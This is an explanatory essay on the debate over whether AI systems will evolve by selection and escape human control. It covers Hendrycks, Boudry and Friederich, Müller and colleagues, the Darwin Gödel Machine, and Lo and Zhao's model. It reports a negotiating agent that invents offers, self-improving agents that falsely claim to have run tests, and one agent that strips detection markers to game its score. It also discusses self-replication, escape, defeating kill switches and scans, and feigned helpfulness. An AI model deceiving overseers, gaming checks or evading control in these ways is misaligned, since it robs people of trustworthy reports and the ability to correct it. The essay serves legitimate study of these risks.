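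Companies and governments compete, so they adopt whichever AI agents get the best results. An agent that waits for a person's approval is slower than one that doesn't, so people gradually hand over more decisions to agents. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and unscrupulous, and expects their owners to want more of them.

Suppose two supermarkets use AI agents to bargain with farmers. One agent invents rival offers and gets milk 5% cheaper. The other supermarket notices the lower price and buys the same agent. Neither company intended to buy an agent that lies, and they may never find out that they did.

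Hendrycks doesn't expect kindness to evolve alongside these traits. Animals make sacrifices mainly for relatives or for others who can repay them, and people would be neither related to far superior AI systems nor able to repay them. He worries less about a machine that suddenly kills everyone than about humans becoming a "second-class species". He accepts that an AI that pursued power to the extreme might fare worse than a more moderate one.

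### Lewontin's three conditions

Hendrycks bases his claim that AI will evolve on a definition by the biologist Richard Lewontin. In 1970 Lewontin named three conditions for natural selection:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Unequal reproduction: some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.
- Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that made the difference.

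Selection needs all three. If every louse were identical, the lotion would kill all of them or none. If a louse survived only because it was behind an ear that the parent missed, its offspring would be no harder to kill than the rest.

The definition doesn't require anything to be alive, and AI products seem to meet it. Versions differ, customers use some more than others, and developers build the next version from the ones that did well. Hendrycks concludes that AI is certainly subject to selection, and that the only open question is how strong the selection will be.

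But the definition also doesn't specify who or what decides which individuals reproduce. A breeder's poodles meet Lewontin's conditions just as well as a population of wolves does. Hendrycks knows this, and he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology.

### What dogs show

Boudry and his co-author, Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen, think this difference matters most. They call a population domesticated if people control its breeding, and feral if it later regains control of its own breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates.

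People have usually killed dogs that attacked them, or at least stopped them from breeding. Dogs vary in temperament, which is partly inherited, and the gentler ones have left more puppies, so all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. The result in many breeds is a meek and obedient animal. A breeding experiment in Siberia shows how fast this can happen. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred silver foxes, choosing parents only by how calmly they behaved towards people. After ten generations, nearly a fifth of the cubs sought human company and whimpered for attention. The same institute bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became fiercer.

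Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through. He uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that AI evolves, but then predicts selfishness, which is a good prediction only when nobody is choosing. They are right, and this leaves a large gap in his argument, because AI companies mostly want obedient products, as their customers and regulators do.

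Domesticated animals can still be dangerous, however, as dogs bred for fighting show. Boudry and Friederich say an AI system that an army had bred to kill would also be domesticated, because people would still control which versions were kept.

Boudry and Friederich also respond to the objection that competition may leave companies with products that none of them wanted. They point to aviation, where airlines compete hard yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate all of them. Hendrycks himself accepts that competition can make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its own designers don't fully understand how it works.

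The airline and supermarket cases also differ in who gets hurt. A crash kills the airline's customers, so they have good reason to demand safety. The lying agent hurts the farmers and saves money for the supermarket that chose it. Selection by customers protects the customers themselves, but Hendrycks's argument still holds where the harm falls on someone else. The supermarket could switch the agent off at any time, though, so the agent would be hostile to the farmers without being a runaway technology.

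### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences (the Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces the abstract). They use "evolvable AI" for systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they describe two ways this might happen. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and people gradually lose control.

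These terms closely match "domesticated" and "feral", so both sides agree that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They disagree about where AI is heading. Müller and colleagues think that it is moving from controlled breeding towards an ecosystem, and that evolution there reliably produces cheats and parasites, even among very simple things.

They also think the danger could come well before AI is as intelligent as people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies. The virus has no brain, but it changes how an infected dog behaves, and the dog's bite passes it on. A self-copying AI could do harm just by using computers and electricity that people need, leaving less for them as it spread. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that evolving physical robots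 could do serious harm with only animal-level intelligence.

Two real systems show what the distinction means in practice.

**Tierra.** Around 1990 the American biologist Tom Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. He put it into a simulated computer with limited memory. Every program got small slices of processor time, and the simulated computer occasionally changed an instruction at random, so copies differed. When the memory filled up, a routine that Ray called the reaper deleted programs, mostly old ones and ones that made errors. Ray gave the programs no goal, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. They only competed for memory and processor time.

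Before long, programs of about 45 instructions appeared that had lost the ability to copy themselves. These parasites ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Because they were short, they took less time to copy, and they multiplied until they had crowded out many of the programs they depended on. Programs that resisted the parasites then spread, and later came programs that took over a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Ray had built the world in which these programs evolved, but nobody had designed them.

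In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. One of its makers told Alife News that people were already using coding agents to help build better ones, so the team decided to try automating the whole process. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a changed version of its code, and runs the new agent on programming tests. If the new agent works, it joins the archive, and agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%.

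| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What makes offspring differ | Random changes to instructions | Edits that a language model writes |
| What offspring inherit | The parent's instructions | The parent's code |
| What makes some leave more offspring | Copying quickly and holding on to memory | High scores on programming tests |
| Who controls reproduction | The programs, inside a simulated computer that Ray could switch off | The researchers, who chose the tests and the rules for picking parents |

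Both systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but only Tierra produced parasites. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that could only exploit its neighbours would fail the programming tests and have no offspring.

Müller and colleagues nevertheless use the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of AI edging towards an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which appeared in Quillette on 19 May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry objects that people chose the tests and that none of the agents reproduced outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeding. The agents also depended on a language model that the experiment never changed, so an agent that escaped would have been useless without access to a model.

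But people who set the test may still not get what they want. Zhang and colleagues reported that some of their agents claimed to have run software tests that they had never run. The team tried to breed this out by scoring agents with a program that looked for certain markers in their records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, without fixing the fault. A breeder who rewards dogs that don't growl can likewise end up with dogs that bite without warning.

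A newer system gives people even less direct control of the test. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a successor in which the program that evaluates the agents evolves along with them. Its makers reason that a fixed test limits how good an agent can become, so the test should get harder as the agents improve. People still run this experiment for their own purposes. But unlike dog breeders, they no longer decide in detail which traits count as good, and the evaluating program can change in ways nobody intended.

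### Is it still breeding if everyone is a breeder?

Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes one central breeder. Companies publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of some AI models, so anyone with the right hardware can copy and alter them. Even if the company that built a model selects for docility, a social media platform may select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal may select for whatever gets past a spam filter.

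Boudry replies that domestication normally had no central planner. Medieval wheat and the older breeds of dog came from thousands of people who each kept the plants and animals they liked, often without thinking of it as breeding. He adds that many breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes one dominant kind of selfish AI less likely. In his view, the criminal is a human with bad intentions, and the resulting harm is like that of a tobacco company making its cigarettes more addictive.

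This is a good answer to the claim that many selectors amount to blind selection, but a poor one to the fear of hostile technology, since addictive cigarettes have killed many people. It also leaves out carelessness. The variety of dog breeds doesn't help if one owner in a thousand leaves the gate open, and this happens more often when there are more owners. Only one lineage has to escape, so the risk depends on how the least careful breeder behaves.

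The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the way developers borrow from each other. Boudry and Friederich argue that when improvements pass freely between unrelated AI systems, the lines of descent become tangled and natural selection weakens. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares the same process with bacteria, which pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from different kinds of bacteria and so don't have to wait for the right mutation. An AI might similarly work out which abilities it lacked, then find code that supplied them. The comparison with bacteria is the better guide, because swapping genes has tangled their lines of descent without making them any easier for hospitals to kill.

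### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers have bred cows for milk and sugar beet for sugar, and neither trait helps the cow or the beet escape human control. Müller and colleagues point out that developers breed AI for cognitive ability, the trait that has let people control other species. If the selected trait also affects whether breeders can stay in control, each successful round of breeding could reduce that control.

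Boudry answers that cleverness and the wish to dominate are separate traits. Developers have made chess programs stronger for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. He thinks a drive for self-preservation has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. That would also rule out instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay running and gain resources. Boudry considers that argument weak and speculative.

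The chess example shows that skill doesn't always bring a loss of control. However, a chess program can only choose chess moves, so a stronger one can't do anything new to its owner. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for programming skill, which software would need to install itself on another computer. Boudry may be right that this skill won't give the agents a drive to escape, but it would make them better able to escape if a mistake or a malicious instruction led them to try.

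Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add a practical difficulty in *Reply to Boudry*, their answer to Boudry's *PNAS* commentary, published in July 2026. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by outward behaviour alone, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks would find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. If customers then gave the system a million tasks a day, it would fail dangerously about ten times a day.

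Boudry accepts that this is a risk but says that breeders always worked this way, since they knew nothing about genes. That is true, and the results were sometimes harmful. In the 1960s American breeders produced the Lenape potato, which they had selected for how it fried. It made excellent crisps but also contained high levels of a natural poison, and the government withdrew it in 1970. People had time to discover the problem because a potato variety stays where it is planted.

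Deception raises the same problem more sharply. Boudry says that AI companies retrain models that deceive people, so selection works against deception. He also argues that a model already in use gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on it. But deception can still affect the next generation. If a company releases the models that pass its safety tests, those that mislead the testers without being caught will spread, so the company selects only against deception it can detect. This holds even if the model is only imitating human writing, which is a separate dispute.

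Boudry and Friederich considered a version of this problem in their first paper. They replied that an AI would have to be somewhat selfish before it had a reason to hide its selfishness, and that a Darwinian account would need deception to build up over many generations without the designers effectively countering it. They wrote that nobody had given a good reason to expect that. The agent that removed the markers is at least a small example of how deception could start. It had no plan, and it got its perfect score only because the test couldn't distinguish a cured agent from one that hid the symptoms.

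### Deleting most of them

Even people who expect AI to stay domesticated have to consider what would happen if some of it escaped. Müller and colleagues warn, and Boudry agrees, that any imperfect control on an evolving population will select for whatever gets around that control.

In an invented example, a million copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them happen to be a variant that is harder to detect. A weekly scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant copies. Between scans, each surviving copy becomes 20.

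| Just before the | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Second scan | 200,000 | 1,000 | 201,000 |
| Third scan | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Fourth scan | 8,000 | 100,000 | 108,000 |
| Fifth scan | 1,600 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,600 |

After two scans the population has fallen by 95%, and the people running them could reasonably think they were winning. Three weeks after the second scan, the population is back to its original size and the scan hardly works. In practice they would notice the rise and write a better scan, which would start the same process again with a different variant.

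A built-in off switch faces the same problem. *Embodied artificial evolution*, a paper on physical machines that evolve, recommends a "kill switch" against what it calls runaway evolution, but warns that evolution tends to produce solutions that designers never thought of. If one copy in a million has a broken switch, pressing the switch leaves only the copies that it can't turn off.

Farmers can try to contain a pest instead of wiping it out. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports that, from long experience in agriculture, people believe a pesticide keeps working for longer when used this way. The surviving ordinary insects compete with the resistant ones for food and hold their numbers down. For escaped AI, this would mean leaving some of it running on other people's computers. Few owners would agree to that, and it is much easier to prevent the first escape.

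### Have computer viruses already tested this?

Boudry doesn't think an escape would be the end of the world. He calls computer viruses the closest thing we have to feral AI. Hackers and defenders have fought for decades, and some viruses rewrite their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up long before every computer was infected. He expects the same with feral AI, which obedient AI systems would help hunt down.

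Boudry's own paper with Friederich contains the best reason to doubt this comparison. It lists most computer viruses among the marginal cases of natural selection, because they reproduce without mutation. All copies of Morris's program of 1988 worked the same way, so a fix for one worked on all of them. Viruses that rewrite their code usually change only its appearance, through a routine that a person wrote, and the hundredth generation is no better at spreading than the first. When viruses do improve, it is generally because a hacker has written a better one, which makes them domesticated in Boudry's terms. The history of computer viruses therefore shows how human attackers fare against human defenders, but it is little evidence about a population that improves without anyone's help.

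Boudry also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. In his view, feral AI would threaten human survival only if one system improved so fast that nobody could respond. This is a reasonable argument against expecting extinction, but a struggle that neither side wins can still be terrible. Smallpox never came close to wiping out humanity, yet it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it.

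The argument also works better for parasites than for competitors. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas a competitor loses nothing when its rival disappears. Boudry himself mentions one exception, the large mammals that our ancestors helped drive to extinction. He thinks it doesn't apply to AI because those animals were no match for humans, while feral AI would face opposition from domesticated AI. That opposition might well be enough if the domesticated systems are as capable as the feral ones and follow instructions. For now, any escaped AI would also depend on people to run the power stations, so it would be in a parasite's position whether or not it took us into account.

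One of Boudry's readers offers a different reason for reassurance, arguing that no AI is wild, although AI could go feral. Feral dogs are still much friendlier than wolves because they inherited traits that people bred into their ancestors, and an escaped AI might likewise stay fairly docile at first. How long it stayed docile would depend on the number of generations, and programs can go through far more generations in a year than dogs can.

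### Can AI systems copy themselves?

In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems can already copy themselves. They cite a 2025 preprint in which systems built on language models did so without explicit instructions, and a 2026 preprint in which models broke into other computers and installed copies there. These demonstrations show what the systems can do when researchers set up the conditions. Müller and colleagues accept that the ability isn't a result of evolution, but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

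A single copy is still far from an evolving population. It has to find a computer powerful enough to run on and stay there unnoticed long enough to make further copies. Large models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and whoever pays for these may check how they are being used. But criminals have secretly mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers for years, so this is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A smaller model is easier to hide but less capable.

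The copies must also differ in ways that they pass on. Copying errors are unlikely to provide these differences, because computers copy files almost perfectly and a random error in a large program is more likely to break it than to improve it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the differences arise when an agent edits its own code, and many of the edits are improvements because a language model has written them with a purpose. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives AI's ability to pass on what it has learned as a reason to expect it to evolve faster than living things.

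So the parts exist, but in different systems. The self-copying experiments have reproduction without inherited improvement, and the Darwin Gödel Machine has inherited improvement, but people control its reproduction. According to The Brighter Side of News, self-improving agents still mostly run in closed test environments. Such environments can fail, as the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 showed. Boudry is right that AI is still domesticated, but that describes how people keep it now and isn't evidence that containment will last.

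Boudry thinks that AI will probably go feral eventually, either by accident or because somebody releases it on purpose, and he supports banning the release of self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and want all AI reproduction to be under central human control that is "absolute and complete". Both sides accept that self-copying AI would be dangerous if it competed and evolved beyond human control. A biologist's review, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, argues that computers cannot take over from humans until they can replicate entirely without our help and keep getting better at it.

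Boudry and Friederich add that escaped AI might not evolve blindly. A very intelligent system could plan its own successors, as engineers do, and would have no reason to leave them to chance. Natural selection would then play no part, but people would still have lost control of which machines get made. Whether the outcome was good would depend on the system's goals.

The two sides also differ over timing. In April, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where Covid was first detected. Boudry objected that the Covid virus came from a line that had evolved in the wild for millions of years, whereas AI has never lived in the wild. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people had known how such diseases arise and could have regulated more strictly beforehand. They also found it alarming that Hendrycks's intuitions matched their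 own. Since they had read Hendrycks and cite him in support, the agreement is weak evidence.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose judging whether an AI agent can "become a lineage" by checking five things: whether it can start new copies of itself, whether changes persist from one copy to the next, what produces those changes, what favors some versions over others, and what the agent can reach, such as a browser or a cloud account. Such checks are needed because intuition and analogy will not show when a system has moved from breeding into something else. The Darwin Gödel Machine would raise concern on several of these points, but not on access to the outside world if its makers kept it closed off. Rana and Singh also want developers to record which version descends from which, much as kennel clubs do for dogs, and would forbid agents from acquiring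 cloud computers on their own. Cloud companies are well placed to enforce that ban, because a self-copying program needs computers to run on and the companies know who is paying for theirs.

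## Mitochondria and mutual dependence: when would machines treat people well?

Most kinds of human cell contain mitochondria, small structures that release energy from food. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria. Well over a billion years ago, one of these bacteria came to live inside another kind of microbe, and its descendants have lived inside cells ever since. A human mitochondrion still has some DNA, but this codes for only 13 of the thousand or so proteins it needs. The genes for the rest are in the cell's nucleus. Mitochondria can no longer live by themselves, and most of the cells that contain them would die without them.

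Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition, a change in which separate units begin to reproduce and undergo selection as one larger unit. Other examples are genes joining into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies.

If people and machines became one unit, as mitochondria and their host cells did, there would be good reason to expect machines to treat people well. Partners that can only reproduce together gain little by harming each other. A mitochondrion that kills its cell, for example, dies with it. But even after all this time, the interests of mitochondria and their hosts don't fully match. Most plants pass on their mitochondria through seeds, not pollen. In common thyme, some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which leaves it more resources for seeds. This helps the mitochondria spread, but the plant's other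 genes lose one of their two ways into the next generation.

### Could people and AI become one unit?

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (*PNAS*, September 2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could. In a passage that Bownds (2025) quotes in a blog post of the same title, they imagine a single AI system spread across the world's institutions. It doesn't copy itself, but it learns from people and increasingly shapes what they do.

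According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people would supply reproduction and energy while the AI served as the information hub. That makes us the mitochondria in this comparison. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise describes people becoming parts of an entity that AI coordinates.

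Rainey and Hochberg list early signs of a merger: AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people and AI shape each other, and people rely on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs that people depend on AI, as a city depends on its electricity grid, but a merger would also require people and AI to reproduce as a unit.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) had already suggested how the offspring might come about. A law would give everyone a personal AI device and require parents to copy its contents to their child's device. Suppose a mother's assistant has learned to spot her family's inherited illness early. Her daughter gets both the genes and the assistant. If families with good assistants raise more children, their genes and software spread together, and natural selection acts on the pair.

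An experiment with bacteria shows that selection on pairs can hold a partnership together. Rainey's colleagues put two strains of one species, one glowing red and the other green, into 60 small wells. Every two days they kept the 30 wells whose mixture was closest to half and half, and used two small samples from each to start 60 new wells. The mixtures were still there after 35 rounds. When the researchers picked wells at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

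However, the experimenters enforced this partnership. Rainey expects that bacteria under these conditions would eventually evolve ways of staying together without help, and theoretical models support him, but this experiment didn't show it happening. Its 35 rounds also took only 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take nearly a thousand years, and a personal assistant may be obsolete before the child who inherits it leaves school. Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". The law could perhaps be passed soon, but the merger it is supposed to produce would take much longer.

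Like AI, tools such as hammers affect who thrives, and parents pass them on to their children. Rainey replies that AI differs because it learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could come to depend on each other much faster. He also worries that a government or a religious group could alter what parents pass on, and so steer families for generations.

Other researchers treat these ideas cautiously. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains Rainey's article, places the article in a "more speculative" line of enquiry. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions without producing a new evolutionary individual.

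### What is missing today

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets out more carefully what a merger would require, applying Lewontin's conditions to the human–AI pair instead of to each partner. Pairs would have to differ from one another, reproduce as pairs, and pass on their organisation to the new pairs, and some kinds of pair would have to leave more offspring than others. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper doesn't predict this will happen.

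Only the first condition clearly holds today. Human–AI pairs vary because people use different AI systems in different ways. But when a couple has a baby, this doesn't create a new human–AI pair. The company that made the parents' chatbot decides when to train the next version, which has no particular connection to their child. Inheritance is mostly missing too. A child may get a parent's old phone with the apps still on it, but this doesn't happen reliably, and the child will probably replace the phone within a few years. And no one has shown that one way of using AI leads to more children than another.

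Even the worldwide AI of the 2025 paper does not fully meet these conditions. Rainey (2026) says that an AI that persists without reproducing can change how natural selection acts on people, but that the combination of people and AI is largely not a full individual unless it reproduces as a unit. He discusses two routes that would go further. In one, parents pass AI on to their children, as in his earlier proposal. In the other, AI systems first become an independent population that copies itself and evolves, and then form a partnership with people. In this second route, people would have to lose control of AI reproduction before they got any benefit from merging.

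Companies might reach this point sooner than families. Firms compete, but they don't normally reproduce. Rainey suggests that an AI holding a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge could change this, because someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit new staff. A coffee chain could open a branch this way in a month. The branches whose systems spread most reliably would become common, and Rainey expects these branches to keep the people who complied with the AI's instructions. Chains already do something similar with printed manuals, but a manual can't revise itself in response to poor results, as an AI could.

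We shouldn't take comfort from the fact that AI comes from us and not from some foreign species, because contagious cancers show that an animal's own cells can become parasites. One tumour that dogs catch from each other, mostly when mating, descends from the cells of a single dog that lived thousands of years ago.

### What the parts give up

Hochberg says that a merger wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because in many major transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisations. Both observations are correct, but stability benefits the whole, and people would care about how they fared as parts. A healthy body feeds its cells while they are useful and disposes of many of them when they aren't. For example, an unborn baby's hands start out as paddles, and the fingers separate because the cells between them die.

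Rainey is less reassuring than his co-author. He notes that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that began a transition will end up in charge. People could become both essential and subordinate, which would protect them from extinction but not from being told what to do. This would be a more complete version of gradual disempowerment, since people would also need the system to have children.

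An evolutionary individual need not have a mind, so the new whole might have no interests of its own to make up for people's loss of autonomy. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation a human–AI combination would need to count as a cognitive individual as well. Without that organisation, the combination couldn't enjoy whatever it gained from people giving up their autonomy.

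### Mutualism without a merger

People and machines could also remain separate and still benefit each other, as bees and flowers do. In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep the exchange fair and make sure people can reverse it. In the paper's simulations, weak or excessive governance can let one side dominate, leave both with little benefit, or hold back AI's development. But the model assumes that governance stabilises the relationship, so the finding that governance helps partly follows from that assumption. The model also doesn't explain why AI systems that help people would outcompete those that don't.

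The answer determines whether Butler was right to expect machines to be kind to us because they depend on us. Lo and Zhao, of the MIT Sloan School of Management, address this question in a draft dated 18 November 2026. Researchers generally call an AI system aligned to the degree that it does what benefits the people it serves, but Lo and Zhao use the word for one specific kind of action.

Their model runs in rounds of training and release, each lasting three months to a year. In every round, an AI instance (roughly, one running copy of an AI model) brings in resources such as money. The instance counts as self-directed if it uses them all to make more copies, and as aligned if it gives up a fraction *c* of them to provide people with a service, such as public health work.

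Instances that share software and infrastructure form a lineage, and each lineage inherits a tendency to help. If that tendency is 20%, a fifth of the lineage's instances help in each round. Tendencies that lead to more copies become more common, though the instances don't reason about people or decide to be kind.

In each round, a shock also hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. It might be a fault in software that every copy uses. Instances then need repair before they can leave any copies. People repair a helpful instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. When *s* is 1, they repair only helpful instances, and when it is 0.5, they are equally likely to repair either kind. People's capacity to repair an instance is *h_H*, and the lineage's capacity to repair it without them is *h_A*.

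### Why a little help pays

Suppose helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources (*c* = 0.1) and a shock comes once in 50 rounds on average (*p* = 0.02). Suppose also that people always choose correctly and AI can't repair itself at all. The table shows four lineages that start at the same size and go through 49 normal rounds and then one shock. Sizes are scaled so that the lineage that never helps reaches 10,000 just before the shock, and each repaired instance counts as one copy.

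| Share of instances that help | Copies before the shock | Copies after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 |
| 20% | 3,716 | 743 |
| 50% | 810 | 405 |
| All | 57 | 57 |

The lineage that never helps is by far the largest until the shock destroys it. Helping works like insurance here, so the lineage that always helps loses nothing in the shock, but it gives up so much growth for this protection that it stays very small. A lineage that helps 20% of the time does best, and over many rounds it will outgrow the others.

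Lo and Zhao derive a formula for the share of helpful actions that selection favours when people offer repairs but no other reward:

aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h_A*/*h_H*)/*r*

Here *r* = 2*s* − 1 is how much more likely people are to repair a helpful instance than a self-directed one. The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1.

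The term *p*/*c* is the value of the insurance, which rises when shocks are more common and falls when helping is more burdensome. The next term subtracts for mistakes, since a self-directed instance that people repair by accident gets the benefit of insurance without giving anything in return. The last term subtracts for self-repair, because AI that can repair itself has less need of human help.

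With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.1, the insurance term is 0.02/0.1, or 20%. If people choose correctly nine times out of ten, *r* is 0.8 and their mistakes subtract 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or 12.25 percentage points, leaving 7.75%. If AI can also repair itself a tenth as well as people can, the last term subtracts another 12.25 points, and nothing is left.

| Accuracy of people's choices (*s*) | AI self-repair compared with human repair (*h_A*/*h_H*) | Aligned share |
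|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10.2% |
| 90% | 0 | 7.75% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *s* for real AI systems. They show how easily the incentive to help people disappears. In the last row, people are right 85% of the time and AI can't survive a shock without them, but selection still favours giving them no help. Under those conditions, Butler's machines would do nothing for us even though they depended on us completely.

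### When everybody gets the benefit

Butler overlooked that machines would also compete with each other. If one AI lineage runs free clinics, people become healthier and richer, and they build more data centres. If every lineage can use the new data centres, the one that runs the clinics gains no more from them than its rivals do, but it also has to pay for the clinics. Its rivals make more copies each round and eventually replace it, even though all the lineages would be better off if they all ran clinics.

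In the model, help survives only if people favour the particular systems that provided it. Repairing those systems after a shock is one way to do this, but rewarding them in normal times can have a much larger effect. Let *B* be the reward, as a fraction of what a self-directed instance normally gains in a round. People still make mistakes about whom to reward, so the advantage of helping is *rB*. If *rB* is at least as large as the cost *c*, helping loses nothing in normal rounds and brings an extra gain in a shock, so selection favours helping all the time.

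At 90% accuracy and a cost of 0.1, the reward has to be at least 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. That would take the favoured share from 7.75% to 100%. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if the benefit, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds the cost. People and machines aren't related, but accurate rewards could take the place of relatedness.

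This is the most encouraging result in the paper, and customers already reward AI products by paying for them. But they pay for what they can see, so a chatbot that flatters a man about his business plan may earn more from him than one that tells him the plan will fail. Paying for flattery counts as a mistake in the model.

Harsh penalties for unhelpful systems can favor systems that only pretend to help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people judge 10% of systems wrongly, helping reduces growth by 10%, and pretending to help reduces it by 15%. If the penalty for seeming unhelpful is a 30% cut in copying, real helpers grow fastest. If people raise it to 90%, pretenders do better, because they always pass the test while one real helper in ten fails it. When people can no longer enforce penalties, only rewards and repairs can keep the helpers competitive.

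Somebody also has to judge AI systems, and a hospital that tests its own carefully pays for work that benefits everyone who uses the improved systems. Lo and Zhao treat careful judgement as an inherited trait, and they find that it dies out when people without it benefit equally. The genetic effect isn't worth worrying about, since lactase persistence took thousands of years to spread and AI changes within months. But their point about free-riding is reasonable. Governments deal with the same problem in restaurants by taxing everyone to pay for hygiene inspectors.

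### How machines stop needing people

Even accurate judges lose their influence if AI learns to repair itself. With *p* = 0.02, *c* = 0.1 and perfect accuracy, selection favours not helping once AI's own repair capacity reaches only about a fifth of ours.

Lo and Zhao also let a lineage choose whether to insure itself against shocks by helping people or by building its own repair systems. At 90% accuracy and with *h_H* taken as 1, each unit of resources put into helping people yields eight units of repair after a shock. Selection favours helping people while the lineage's own systems yield less than that. Once they yield more, selection favours putting nothing into helping people, even though the lineage is as cautious as before.

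Human help can become less important to AI even if AI gets no better at repairing itself. If people can carry out only a fixed amount of repair and the number of AI instances doubles, each instance gets half as much help. Its own repair capacity then matters twice as much relative to that help. Software fixes can avoid this problem because one fix can serve any number of copies, but replacing burnt-out hardware doesn't.

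### When some help is too little

Selection might favour some help and still leave people worse off, because the share of helpful actions that is best for AI copying does not depend on how much help people need. Lo and Zhao assume that each helpful action raises human population growth, that each self-directed action lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant.

If the effects can grow without limit, the share of helpful actions people need is the harm from a self-directed action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a helpful action. If a helpful action does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, at least half of all actions must be helpful. At the 10.2% share in the second row of the table above, each helpful action would have to do almost nine times as much good as a self-directed one does harm. If AI's share of helpful actions were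 lower than people need, and AI could outgrow people without their repairs, the human population in the model would eventually decline towards zero.

More people can do more repairs, which makes helping them more worthwhile, so human growth and AI helpfulness reinforce each other if growth lasts long enough. Chance can decide whether it does. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different shocks, and people reached that point within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one run, five shocks in the first generation held AI back long enough for people to succeed, while another run had only one shock in that generation, and AI multiplied so quickly that people began to die out.

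Butler's argument holds up better if AI can't repair itself at all, because an AI that harms people is then harming those it needs for repairs. As the human population falls, each shock does more damage to the AI, its influence shrinks, and the population can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, such an AI can't drive people to extinction, though it can still harm them. The proof sets no minimum population above zero, so it allows a disaster that kills most people.

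### Which assumptions carry the result

The favoured share of 20% depends on instances in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others don't. Real instances may coordinate, according to the paper's limitations section, and copies of the same model do tend to behave alike. An appendix works out the extreme case, in which the whole lineage does the same thing in each round. Selection then favours either constant help or none. With the same *p* and *c*, and no self-repair, people would have to be right more than 99.4% of the time to get any help, compared with about 86% when instances act independently. Above that threshold they would get full help, but it would end if the machines' self-repair capacity reached just 0.6% of people's.

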